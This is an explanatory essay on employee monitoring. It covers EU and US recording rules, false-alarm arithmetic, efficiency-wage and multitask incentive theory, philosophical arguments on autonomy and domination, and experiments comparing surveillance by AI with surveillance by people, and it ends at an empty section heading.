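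The main EU recording rule is in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), known as MiFID II. Investment firms must record telephone calls and electronic communications that relate to client orders or to trades on the firm's own account, including conversations intended to lead to a trade, even if the trade never happens. They must keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. They must also take reasonable steps to stop employees from discussing such business on private phones that the firm cannot record. *Recording of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2016), an answer from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, applies the same test to internal calls, so a firm must record two traders discussing an order but need not record their unrelated conversations.

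A separate EU provision, Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation (*Prevention and detection of market abuse*), requires trading venues to have systems for preventing and detecting insider dealing, and to report suspicious orders and transactions. Detection can therefore start from the trades. If someone buys heavily the day before a takeover, investigators can look up that person's messages.

None of these rules requires a firm to count keystrokes, take screenshots of every employee's desktop or compute activity scores for all staff, though a compliance officer could argue that US advisers have to design their own policies and that wide monitoring is a cautious way to do it. Activity scores would do little to reveal a leak, because a banker can type a tip about a takeover in ten words and still have an ordinary activity rate. Scoring a receptionist who never sees confidential deals would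 help even less.

Firms keep more communications than the rules require, partly because they fear fines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged more than 100 firms over "off-channel" communications, such as business texts on personal phones, and collected $2.2 billion in fines, according to Gibson Dunn's *SIFMA Asks the SEC to Significantly Reduce Recordkeeping Obligations* (2025). SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, wants narrower rules. In its *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), 44 percent of the firms surveyed had not permanently deleted communications they had judged unnecessary to keep.

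SIFMA has an interest in the outcome, and it describes its surveys as small and informal. It also wrongly concludes that large firms may keep more than a trillion communications a year. Its figure of 28 million on a typical weekday comes to 7 billion over 250 working days. The finding about deletion is more believable, since a firm risks a fine if it deletes the wrong message but only pays for storage if it keeps too many.

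ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned an October proposal to clarify or remove the rule's phrase "business as such."

### Harassment in messages

People who are harassed at work often have good reason to keep quiet, especially if the harasser decides their pay. Software that detected abusive messages could reveal the harassment without requiring the victim to complain. It would also preserve the evidence if the sender later deleted the messages.

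Only two of the 15 vendors in the Delft study mentioned spotting inappropriate behaviour as a use of monitoring. One of them, Kickidler, gave the example of ending a case of office stalking. Gelman and colleagues list protection against harassment among the purposes of email monitoring.

The simplest tools check messages against the employer's list of words and phrases and send an alert when one matches. Others use sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotion in text or looks for changes in how a person usually writes. A third kind uses a classifier, a model trained on messages that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It scores each new message, and the employer decides how high the score must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent messages.

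All three methods miss anything outside the channels they scan, such as a remark in a corridor, a hand on a shoulder or a message between private phones. A careful harasser who knows about the scanning can move to unscanned ones. Gelman and colleagues expect that malicious insiders may also turn to outside channels once they know about the monitoring.

Even messages that the software can read are hard to judge without context. "Are you free for a drink tonight?" is harmless from a friend but may be harassment the twelfth time a manager sends it to a trainee who keeps declining. A keyword list would miss all twelve messages, but it might flag the trainee's complaint to human resources if she quotes something cruder that he wrote. Laksanadjaja and Oviedo-Trespalacios similarly note that sentiment analysis needs to account for tone and context as well as words.

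Neither the vendors' claims in the Delft study nor the review by Gelman and colleagues includes a measurement of whether scanning reduces harassment. Counting alerts would not be enough to show this, because alerts can also fall when harassers move to channels that aren't scanned. Formal complaints are also ambiguous, since they may rise when victims start to trust the process. A good way to evaluate scanning would be to introduce it in some offices before others and use anonymous surveys to compare how often staff experience harassment.

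### Why most alarms are false

Software that looks for thieves, inside traders or harassers is looking for a small number of people in a large workforce. This makes most of its alarms false even when it is quite accurate. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10,000 employees are offenders, and that a detector catches 90 percent of offenders and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

| | Offenders | Innocent staff |
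|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

The detector flags about 109 people, of whom 9, or about 8 percent, are guilty. A manager who assumes that a flagged employee is an offender will be wrong eleven times out of twelve. For half of the flagged people to be guilty, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand innocent employees.

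Repeated scans falsely flag more people. If the company runs the detector every month and its errors are independent from month to month, an innocent employee has about an 11 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. In this company, that is more than 1,100 people.

Supporters of such tools can reasonably reply that a flag only starts a human inquiry. A flagged employee has about a 1 in 12 chance of being an offender, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a randomly chosen employee before the scan, so flags help investigators decide where to look. If their inquiry is as accurate as the detector and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, they will confirm about eight of the nine flagged offenders and wrongly condemn one innocent person.

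But this works only if the inquiry is independent. An investigator who already suspects the employee and only rereads the flagged message is likely to repeat the software's mistake. She needs time and other evidence, such as file logs, witnesses and the employee's own explanation. At four hours per case, 109 cases would take one person nearly eleven weeks, so a company that allows two weeks will get hurried decisions. Until the inquiry ends, the employer has to hold off on penalties, including quietly passing over flagged employees for promotion. It should also record how each case ends, or it will never learn how many of its alarms are false. In finance, EU rules require trading venues to keep an appropriate level of human analysis in their monitoring for market abuse.

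Monitoring fewer people can also make it more likely that a flagged person is guilty. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 employees can open the sensitive files, and 8 of the 10 offenders are among them. If the company scans only those 500, the same detector catches about 7 offenders and raises about 5 false alarms. It misses 2 more offenders than before, but about 60 percent of the people it flags are now guilty, and an investigator can look into all 12 cases properly.

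Gelman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the security team's perspective. They warn of alert fatigue, in which analysts receive so many low-value alerts that they miss important ones. They recommend that employers collect only the data they need to deal with risks they can document, tell staff about the monitoring, and limit the warning signs they track to behaviour at work. They did not test whether this catches more insiders, and they call for research on the question. They also want detection tools to include psychological indicators but exclude personality traits, and an employer may struggle to tell the two apart.

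### Safety and overwork

Safety is a stronger justification for monitoring than most others, at least in jobs where a lapse of attention is dangerous. A delivery driver who looks at a phone for a few seconds can kill someone, and a camera in the cab can warn the driver at once. It also protects pedestrians, who have no say in how the company trains its staff. The same argument does not apply to someone writing reports at home.

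How the employer responds matters as much as the camera. If the software wrongly flags a glance at a mirror as distraction, a warning tone does the driver no harm, but an automatic penalty may reduce his pay. Gelman and colleagues report that Amazon used AI cameras to monitor the safety of its delivery drivers and punished them for violations an algorithm identified. They give no crash figures, so the example doesn't show whether the cameras made anyone safer.

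Vendors also present monitoring as a way to protect workers from overwork. A manager in an office could see who was still there at nine in the evening, but people at home can work late for months without anyone noticing unless their hours are logged. Nine of the 15 vendors in the Delft study said their software could improve mental health or well-being, usually by helping managers catch burnout early. ActivTrak adds that managers can use the data to argue for more staff or later deadlines.

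Monitoring meant to improve workers' well-being may itself cause stress, a risk that only four of the 15 vendors acknowledged. One of the four, Insightful, also suggested that hidden monitoring could relieve this stress, since people worry less about monitoring they don't know about.

To warn about overwork, the software needs only the times people start and stop work. It could show these to the worker alone, or give managers a team average. Keystrokes and screenshots add little. A manager who sees individual hours may start to treat the employee who logs off at five as the problem, instead of noticing who is overworked, as the vendor intended.

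### Function creep

The Midwestern bank that timed its staff from database logs was an early case of function creep. Such reuse happens easily because once a company has installed the software and stored the data, a second use costs almost nothing, and nobody has to make the case for monitoring again. Employees who accepted monitoring as a defence against theft may find a manager citing the data in their annual review.

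Gelman and colleagues describe two modern cases. Barclays introduced software that measured how long staff worked at their desks. At first the software gave the bank's leaders only anonymous figures, but the bank later extended it to track individuals. In France, Amazon's warehouse workers used handheld scanners to process goods. The scanners were not designed for surveillance, but the company used the timing of the scans to measure each worker's productivity and used those measurements in employment decisions.

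Employers are sometimes justified in reusing monitoring data for a new purpose. An employer who finds evidence of fraud while checking a security log can hardly be expected to ignore it. Routine reuse is a problem because data good enough for one purpose may be poor evidence for another. A scanner log reliably shows where a parcel is, but it does not explain a gap between two scans.

Bales and Stone (2020), in *The Invisible Web at Work*, fear that monitoring data will become a "permanent electronic resume" that predicts a person's performance, loyalty, likelihood of supporting a union and future health costs. The summary of their article says this record will follow workers from job to job, but the introduction says only that companies could share it, which is the safer claim. Even unshared data could harm workers, since an employer could use its own predictions about union support when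 deciding whom to promote.

An employer can make function creep harder by keeping security data separate from other personnel data. The security team can hold the file logs, delete them after a set period and release them to human resources only for a specific investigation. This works only if the employer also distinguishes security from its other reasons for monitoring, and even advocates of focused monitoring sometimes blur them. Gelman and colleagues list productivity monitoring among the ways to spot careless insiders, which would let an employer collect activity scores for everyone as a security measure.

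## What theory predicts about effort, pay and power

Economists study monitoring as part of the principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do a job but cannot see how hard the agent tries. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) attributes the difficulty to the principal and agent wanting different things and to the principal's imperfect measures of performance. If an employer could verify effort, it could pay a fixed wage on condition that the worker tried hard enough. Without that verification, it has to worry that the worker will loaf. The basic prediction is therefore that observation raises effort.

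Holmström's informativeness principle holds that a contract should use anything the employer observes that reveals something about what the worker chose to do, and leave out the rest. Judging by the weak link that Beller and colleagues found at Microsoft, activity records reveal a little, so the contract should give them some weight, but not much.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a formula for that weight. For a single task, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is:

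bonus = V ÷ (1 + ρcσ²)

Here V is what one more unit of effort is worth to the employer, ρ is how strongly the worker dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort gets harder for the worker, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. When the measure is noisy, part of the worker's pay depends on chance, and the employer has to raise base pay to make up for it. Suppose V is $100 and ρc is 1. The best bonus is then $50 a unit if the error variance is 1, but $10 if it is 9. Monitoring that reduces the error lets the employer offer a bigger bonus, and workers respond by trying harder.

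### The wage that deters shirking

An employer can also pay a flat wage and fire anyone it catches shirking. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out what this requires. The threat has no force if a dismissed worker can walk into an equally good job the next day. The job has to be worth more than the worker's alternative, so the employer pays a premium, and economists call the result an efficiency wage. Workers will make the effort only if:

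w ≥ z + e + e(r + s)/q

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | The wage |
| z | The value of being unemployed, per year, including benefits and the prospect of a new job |
| e | The cost to the worker of a year's effort, in money |
| r | The discount rate, or how much less the worker values money that comes later |
| s | The rate of ordinary job loss, for reasons unrelated to shirking |
| q | The rate at which the employer catches a shirker |

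The condition comes from comparing the effort a worker saves by shirking with the risk of losing her job. Each year, an honest worker is w − e − z better off than she would be unemployed. She discounts later years and expects to lose the job eventually anyway, so the job is worth (w − e − z)/(r + s) more to her than unemployment. Shirking saves her e a year, but she then loses the job at rate q. She works if q times the job's advantage over unemployment is at least e, which rearranges to the condition.

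Suppose z and e are each $10,000 a year and r + s = 0.2. If q is 0.5, a shirker lasts two years on average, and the employer has to pay $10,000 + $10,000 + $4,000, or $24,000 a year. If monitoring software raises q to 2, a shirker lasts six months on average, and the required wage falls to $10,000 + $10,000 + $1,000, or $21,000.

Workers in the model make the full effort at both wages, so the software only lowers the wage the employer has to pay for that effort. A study that measured output alone could find no effect even though the software had done what the employer bought it for. The wage falls by an eighth, but the worker's yearly gain from having the job falls by three quarters, from $4,000 to $1,000.

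The condition assumes that the employer never fires an honest worker by mistake, which is doubtful when the software records reading as idleness. If honest workers lose their jobs to false accusations at a rate f, working honestly protects them less from being fired, and the job is worth less because it may end unfairly. The last term of the condition becomes e(r + s + f)/(q − f). If f is 0.2, or one wrongful dismissal every five years for each worker, the required wage with the software is about $22,200, and the mistakes cancel two fifths of the saving. If f is 0.5, the wage is about $24,700, more than the company paid before it bought the software.

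Some accusations of shirking may be dishonest. Shapiro and Stiglitz considered an alternative to high wages, in which workers post a bond and forfeit it if the firm catches them shirking. They noted that the firm would have a reason to claim that a worker had shirked, because it would keep the bond, and that outsiders could not easily check the claim. An employer who can withhold a bonus because of a score has the same incentive, particularly if workers can't see how the software calculated the score. Concern for its reputation may restrain the employer, but job applicants often don't know how it has treated previous staff.

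### Who gets the savings

The $3,000 the worker loses goes to the company's owners, less the cost of the monitoring. Acemoglu and Newman (2002), in *The labor market and corporate structure*, therefore call monitoring "rent-seeking", meaning that a company spends resources to capture money rather than to produce anything. In their model, the company adds monitoring as long as each extra dollar spent on it cuts wages by more than a dollar. This leads to more monitoring than would maximize total output, because a wage cut only transfers money, while monitoring uses up supervisors' time.

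Suppose closer supervision costs $2,500 per worker and cuts the wage by $3,000. The company gains $500, the worker loses $3,000, and the economy uses up $2,500 without producing anything more. If software does the same job for $100, the company gains $2,900 and the waste falls to $100, but the worker still loses $3,000. Cheap software therefore weakens the objection that monitoring is inefficient, but not the objection that it shifts money from workers to the company.

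Defenders of monitoring can reply from the same theory that high wages discourage hiring. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that pay above workers' opportunity cost, whether it comes from efficiency wages, bargaining, licensing or norms, keeps employment in those jobs below the efficient level. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, better monitoring lowers both wages and unemployment. If employers catch every shirker instantly, the labour market clears, as lecture slides from Reed College show. More hiring also makes it easier to find another job, which raises z and pushes wages back up. In his lecture notes *Efficiency Wages*, Acemoglu (2024) shows this by including the unemployment rate in the condition. The lower the rate, the more employers have to pay to prevent shirking.

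This reply is correct as far as it goes, but z also depends on how good the new job is. When employers pay only as much as they must, a job is worth exactly e/q more than unemployment. That comes to $20,000 when q is 0.5 and $5,000 when q is 2. If there are no unemployment benefits, z is this sum multiplied by the rate at which unemployed people find work. Once every employer has the software, jobs have to become four times as easy to find just to keep z where it was:

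| | Average time to find a job | z | Required wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 24 months | $10,000 | $24,000 |
| With it, no extra hiring | 24 months | $2,500 | $13,500 |
| With it, some extra hiring | 6 months | $10,000 | $21,000 |
| With it, a great deal of extra hiring | 4.6 months | $13,000 | $24,000 |

Workers could therefore lose much more than $3,000 or end up better off, depending on how many more people companies would hire as labour got cheaper. If each extra worker adds almost as much as the last, companies hire until competition has restored the wage. Shapiro and Stiglitz found that even then, companies that choose their own level of monitoring set it too high, because each ignores how its hiring affects discipline at other companies. They also found that a tax on monitoring would raise welfare.

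Acemoglu and Newman are more cautious about remedies. In their basic model, wasteful monitoring lowers total output, but no policy could make workers better off without hurting owners. A minimum wage above the going rate would reduce monitoring, because workers with more to lose need less watching, but it would also reduce employment. Over some range of minimum wages, the savings on monitoring could outweigh the lost jobs.

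They also predict that monitoring should be heaviest where workers have few alternatives. Where workers are scarce, competition sets the wage, so monitoring cannot push it down, and companies that have to pay well anyway can rely on workers' fear of losing a good job. The prediction fits Negrón's observation that employers try out intrusive tools on the workers with the least power. Acemoglu and Newman's own evidence is that the United States and Canada had more managers per worker than Japan, Spain, Italy and Norway. This is weak support, because countries define managers differently and managers do more than watch people.

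### Paying for what the software can count

Most jobs mix several kinds of effort, though so far we have treated effort as a single thing that a worker supplies more or less of. A support agent can spend an hour closing tickets, which the software counts, or finding out why customers keep sending the same complaint, which it doesn't. If the company pays by the ticket, the agent will close tickets and the complaints will continue.

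Holmström and Milgrom analyse a homeowner who hires a builder. She can easily check whether he finishes on time, but she can't measure his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose the builder finds an hour of work equally burdensome whichever task he spends it on, and the job is worthless to the homeowner if he spends no time on the things she can't measure. Then any bonus for speed, however small, leads him to spend all his time on finishing quickly. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum and no bonus. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, so the result doesn't depend on the usual concern that noisy measures make pay risky.

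The result depends on builders doing some careful work without a bonus for it. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people may enjoy working up to a point, whereas Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that workers do nothing useful unless the employer gives them a reason to.

In less extreme cases a smaller bonus is best. If the employer measures one task perfectly and another not at all, the best rate is:

bonus = V₁ − dV₂

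V₁ and V₂ are the values of another hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is the time the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured one gains. Suppose an hour of tickets is worth $30 and an hour of investigation $40. If each extra hour on tickets takes half an hour from investigation, the best bonus is $10. If it takes 45 minutes, the best bonus is zero, and if it takes longer, the company would do better to discourage ticket-closing. When one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the best bonus is above $30. A company that wants to reward staff for their activity scores therefore needs to know what they would stop doing, which the scores don't measure.

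Holmström and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees also own the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to protect it while pursuing sales. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. The pattern fits the theory, but it concerns pay and ownership and provides no direct evidence about workers whose employers record their keystrokes.

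The theory also offers employers a limited defence of monitoring. When a company can't measure good work, it can still discourage other activities, for example by restricting personal business during working hours. Holmström and Milgrom find that such limits should be strictest where performance is hardest to measure. That could justify blocking shopping sites for a researcher whose output takes a year to judge, but not ranking her by her clicks. Blocking the sites also wouldn't help her decide how to divide her day between reading and writing.

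This kind of distortion requires workers to believe that their scores might have consequences. If they knew that a manager collected activity rates but never acted on them, they would have no reason to change what they do. But staff often have to guess, as at Salesforce, and people who suspect that a number is used to judge them have a reason to try to improve it, even if it isn't.

### Monitoring as distrust

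Monitoring can also change how willingly people work. Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, argues that workers and employers often have a psychological contract, a set of unwritten expectations about how each will treat the other. Workers who have one take tighter monitoring as a sign of distrust and reduce their effort. Frey calls this crowding out. An accountant who used to stay late to finish the month's books may start leaving at five once her employer asks for proof that she was at her desk.

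Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, describe two effects of monitoring that can oppose each other. A worker raises her performance until the cost to her of doing a little more equals the benefit. Monitoring disciplines her by making shirking riskier, which in effect lowers the cost of performing, but it may also reduce the satisfaction she gets from performing. If the cost of an extra unit falls by $3 and the satisfaction from it falls by the equivalent of $5, she does less. If the satisfaction falls by only $1, she does more.

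Frey and Jegen trace crowding out to a loss of self-determination and self-esteem. They expect it when people see an intervention as controlling, and the opposite effect when people see it as supportive. They describe a patient who kept forgetting her blood-pressure medicine despite her doctor's warnings, but began taking it after a new doctor asked what time of day would suit her best. Controlling and developmental monitoring differ in a similar way, which implies that the same record could raise or lower effort depending on how the manager uses it.

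A theory that says monitoring can either raise or lower effort is testable only if it specifies in advance when each effect should dominate. Frey predicts that crowding out will dominate in personal relationships and discipline in abstract ones, such as those in a competitive market. Monitoring should therefore reduce effort more often with a long-serving employee who knows the boss than with a freelancer on a two-week contract for a client abroad.

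Economists doubted that the effect mattered in practice. One review that Frey and Jegen quote found little conclusive evidence of it, particularly in workplaces, and some psychologists called it largely a myth. In response, Frey and Jegen cite a later analysis of 68 experiments, in which tangible rewards reduced people's interest in tasks they had found interesting. The analysis also suggests a limit, because people cannot lose interest in a task that bored them from the start. Someone who enters invoice numbers all day may never have enjoyed the task, but she can still become less loyal to her employer. The analysis covered rewards rather than surveillance, but controlled experiments have since tested the distrust argument more directly.

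Crowding out could also mislead a manager who tries to check for it. In Frey and Jegen's account, once workers have lost all intrinsic motivation, stronger incentives raise their effort in the ordinary way. A manager whose staff have already reached that point may see effort rise with each increase in monitoring, and wrongly conclude that the staff always needed watching.

### Autonomy and domination

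A worker whose pay and output stay the same may still object to being watched. One reason is autonomy. In her Tanner Lectures, the basis of her book *Private Government*, the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson contrasts the craft workshop with the factory. The master of a workshop did the same work as his journeymen in the same room, so he could not impose a pace he was unwilling to keep himself. Factory owners did not work alongside their employees, and they set the pace by the clock and the machine. Monitoring software allows a similar separation in office work, because a manager can demand 50 active minutes an hour without ever having tried it.

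Losing autonomy at work doesn't always harm the worker. A nurse who has to follow a checklist before giving a drug has less control over her work, but her patients are safer. Anyone who takes a job agrees to some direction. The objection to losing autonomy is strongest when the employer takes away more control than the work requires, for example by fixing the order in which a translator reads, drafts and revises when only the finished translation matters.

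Domination is a different complaint. *Are Workers Dominated?* (O'Shea, 2019) quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. This holds even if he never interferes. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind whenever he wished. Dominated people may learn to flatter and to avoid giving offence.

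Loss of autonomy and domination can occur separately. A designer might plan her own days while her employer stores a screenshot every ten minutes. Her manager has never opened the archive, but he may search it at any time and dismiss her for whatever he finds. She has a great deal of autonomy, but he dominates her. A crane operator may follow strict instructions all day under rules that his union negotiated and an independent panel enforces. He has little autonomy, but nobody can interfere with him at will.

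Anderson argues in *Private Government* that modern firms resemble authoritarian governments, though they present employment as a free contract between equals (summarised in Singer 2017, *Book Review*). She calls employers' authority "sweeping, arbitrary, and unaccountable". Monitoring adds to this authority by making pretexts easier to find. Anyone's record for a year will contain some long pauses and a few personal websites, so a manager who wants to get rid of someone for another reason can look for an excuse there.

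But records can also limit a manager's power. A manager who has to justify a dismissal with data that the worker can see and challenge has less freedom than one who can rely on a general impression. On Pettit's account, whether monitoring increases domination depends largely on who controls the record. Hidden software with undisclosed rules increases it, while a log of working hours that the worker can use to claim unpaid overtime may reduce it.

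Some philosophers reject the idea that unused power takes away freedom. *Freedom and Actual Interference* argues that only actual interference does, and that a law which interferes a little can still increase freedom by preventing greater interference. On that view, the designer with the unopened archive has lost no freedom yet. Pettit's supporters can reply that she may already be choosing her words and websites with her manager in mind, a change that would not be included in a count of actual interference.

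Pettit defines interference as making someone's choices worse than a baseline set by local custom. O'Shea objects that this is hard to apply to work, where workers and employers have always fought over what is normal, from the length of the day to sick pay. The problem is acute for monitoring, because if enough companies count keystrokes, the practice becomes normal. Under Pettit's definition it would then no longer be interference, just when it had become hardest to avoid. O'Shea proposes asking instead whether someone has arbitrary power over the capabilities a person needs to live as an equal citizen. That test doesn't change with custom, though it requires agreement on what those capabilities are.

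### Consent and the freedom to quit

On the opposing view, monitoring is a term of employment like night shifts or a long commute. Anderson, who rejects this view, describes it in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace* as the claim that workers get something in return for each unpleasant thing an employer wants, either through negotiation or because employers compete for staff. A law against monitoring would then infringe both sides' freedom of contract. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, whom O'Shea quotes, went further and said that a firm has "no power of fiat" beyond ordinary market contracting, and that an employer who fires a worker is like a shopper who changes grocers.

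The efficiency-wage model gives this view some support. Suppose workers dislike being watched as much as they would dislike losing $4,000 a year. To give them enough reason to protect their jobs, a company with the software would have to raise the $21,000 wage to $25,000. That is more than the $24,000 it paid before, so it would do without the software. The company would make this choice in its own interest, without workers having to bargain, as long as they knew about the monitoring and cared about it.

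Hidden monitoring fails this test because workers can't ask to be compensated for monitoring they don't know about. Vague disclosure is nearly as bad, because a worker who has agreed to "activity monitoring" may not know whether that means a list of the applications she uses or a live view of her screen.

Even a worker who gives informed consent to monitoring may be worse off than she was before it. In the example where she doesn't mind being watched, she takes the $21,000 job because it leaves her $1,000 a year better off than unemployment. Before the software, the job left her $4,000 better off. Her agreement shows that the job is better than having none, but the employer has still taken three quarters of what she used to gain from it.

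Being able to quit protects workers with good alternatives, because an employer who fears losing them will be careful. But in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the threat of dismissal works only if losing the job leaves workers worse off. If they could immediately find equally good jobs, everyone would shirk, however closely the employer watched. A company that relies on this threat to make monitoring effective can't also claim that its workers could leave without being worse off. It could avoid the contradiction by using another punishment, such as withholding a bonus, but workers who can leave freely won't put up with much of that either.

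O'Shea argues that a person can consent to an arrangement and still be subject to arbitrary power. Someone may agree to serve a master in return for food or protection, and may even be wise to do so, yet set no limit on what the master does next. Employment law does set limits, but it usually leaves the pace and details of the work to the employer. Pettit puts more faith in markets. He thinks workers are dominated when they sign contracts under the threat of destitution, but much less so when many employers compete for them or the state supports the unemployed.

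*Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* disputes this, arguing that competition itself forces employers to use their power against workers' interests, even where everyone has an unconditional income. That claim seems too strong for monitoring. With a secure income, a worker could refuse a job that required a webcam, and employers who needed her would have to offer something better. But an income would protect her less if every employer in her field used the same software. *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* describes theories of arbitrary power that arises from economic processes no single person controls. For example, a call-centre worker may be able to choose among ten employers, but if all ten time her pauses, she can't avoid being timed by changing jobs.

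## What controlled experiments find

In theory, monitoring can raise or lower effort. Comparing monitored workplaces with unmonitored ones doesn't settle which it does, since employers may monitor most closely where they already have problems. In an experiment, researchers decide at random whom to monitor, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

### When the employer sets a minimum

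The best-known experiment on distrust, Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), involves no monitoring software. It pairs participants, one as the principal and the other as the agent. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent decides how many points to give up, and the principal receives twice that number, so an agent who gives up 30 keeps 90 and the principal gets 60. Before the agent chooses, the principal can set a minimum, such as 10 points, or let the agent give any amount.

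Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Agents who cared only about money would have given nothing when free to choose and exactly the minimum when one was imposed, so the principal should always have imposed it. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a signal of distrust, as Frey's theory predicts.

A stricter minimum did not steadily raise or lower what the principal earned. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose four of ten agents are selfish, and the other six would each give 30 points if left free but cut back when controlled:

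| Minimum | Each selfish agent gives | Each of the others gives | Principal's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 26 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The low minimum offends the generous agents and forces the selfish ones to give only a little. The high minimum also offends the generous agents, but it forces everyone to give so much that the principal still ends up better off than with no minimum.

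Later experiments found weaker reactions under some conditions. Kessler and Leider (2012) let the two sides make informal agreements, and a minimum they had both accepted often did not reduce effort. In a later version of the game, the minimum no longer reduced effort when it bound the principal as well as the agent. Workers might therefore resent monitoring software less if it also monitored their managers.

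The game also differs from monitoring in that the principal learns nothing by imposing a minimum. A minimum forces the agent to give, whereas monitoring only makes it riskier not to, so strict monitoring may not benefit the principal as a strict minimum can. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) describes an experiment by Dickinson and Villeval (2008) which found that monitoring beyond a certain threshold reduced effort.

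### Monitoring and rule-breaking

In *Stripped of Agency*, which combines a survey with an experiment, Chase Thiel of the University of Wyoming and his colleagues found more counterproductive work behaviour under monitoring, even though employers may install the software to stop theft or loafing. The survey covered more than 100 employees, according to Advisory Board's *Why intensive employee monitoring can actually backfire* (2022), and monitored employees reported breaking more rules. The survey result alone could mean that employers monitor the people who already break rules.

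In one experiment, researchers gave 200 US employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those employees were more likely to cheat, Mellor (2022) reported in Fortune. The experiment is good evidence that monitoring can cause cheating on a short task. It is weaker evidence about stealing equipment or sabotaging work, which the researchers could not stage in the same way.

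The proposed mechanism, which Thiel explained in BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, is that frequently monitored workers stop feeling in control of their choices and so lose some of their sense of moral responsibility. This differs from resentment, which may lead a cashier to steal to get even for being on camera. A cashier who has lost her sense of responsibility may instead think she no longer needs to catch mistakes in the till because the camera will.

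Thiel added that employees who felt their company generally treated them fairly reacted less badly to monitoring. If so, monitoring is most likely to backfire at a company whose staff already feel mistreated, which may also be where managers most want to install it. He also suggested that monitored employees may not perform better, but the research he was describing was about rule-breaking, and a person can cheat more while producing more.

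### Software or a person

Many recent experiments test whether people react differently when software watches them than when a person does. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) expected software to feel more restrictive. People tend to think that an algorithm will miss the context a human observer would use to understand what they meant. They may therefore limit themselves to behaviour that no algorithm could misread. One student, for example, tried to sit like a mannequin during exams monitored by software.

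In the first study, 107 American adults each recalled one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their autonomy at 2.81 under AI and 3.32 under a person. Their desire to resist, for example by criticising or gaming the monitoring, was 3.54 under AI and 2.93 under a person. The researchers did not control which occasions people recalled, so a participant might have compared a stressful online exam with a review by a kind boss.

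In the second study, 157 students met in groups on Zoom and spent three minutes thinking up themes for a theme park. The researchers told the groups that either a research assistant or an AI, assigned at random, was evaluating their work as they went. The "AI" was a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". The groups then received a message that they were not coming up with enough ideas. Afterward, each student had five minutes alone to invent attractions for the park.

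Students monitored by the supposed AI came up with 6.07 attractions on average, 27 percent fewer than the 8.37 from students monitored by the assistant. When the researchers invited feedback, 31 percent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 percent of the other group. But two other differences between the groups might have affected the students. The AI account stayed in the room throughout and sent its message in writing, while the assistant came in, delivered the message aloud and left.

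Schlund and Zitek removed both differences in a third study with 117 participants. The assistant now appeared only as a name on the screen, stayed for the whole task and sent the same written message. The gaps shrank but remained:

| Third study | AI | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.91 | 4.61 |
| Criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| Attractions invented | 6.18 | 7.74 |

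There were so few participants that the true performance loss could be anywhere from about a quarter of an attraction to nearly three. The researchers had also decided in advance to tell people that they were falling short, and that message may have mattered as much as the monitoring. One student in the second study complained that the AI went off while people were just trying to think, and an employee whose activity score drops while she reads could make the same complaint.

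Neither study included an unmonitored group, so the AI may have discouraged people, or the human may have spurred them on. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) supports the second explanation. In its online experiment, participants worked on a real task under light, medium or heavy control by either a human principal or an algorithm. Human control raised performance, even when it was heavy, while control by the algorithm had no effect.

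This gain came with a loss of trust in the employer. After the task, participants played a game in which they could entrust some of their own money to the principal, and those whom a human had controlled were less likely to entrust any. Exploratory analyses also suggested that people disliked human control more than control by an algorithm, the reverse of what Schlund and Zitek found. Both pairs of researchers found that people perform better under a human than under software.

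Strobel, an economist at Hamburg University of Technology, likewise found that participants chose more effort when a human manager set the performance threshold for a bonus than when an automated process did. They chose a level of effort instead of performing a task, so the experiment measured how much effort people are willing to make at a stated cost.

By contrast, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) cites experiments in which AI management raised productivity because workers valued its consistency and impartiality, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased. A worker whose supervisor has twice passed her over for promotion has more reason to fear favouritism than a student whom a research assistant watches for eight minutes, and may well prefer the software.

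The finding in the paper's title would please an employer, but workers who accept lower pay from an AI manager without losing motivation still have less money. An experiment that measures only effort would not detect that loss.

### Writing for an AI judge

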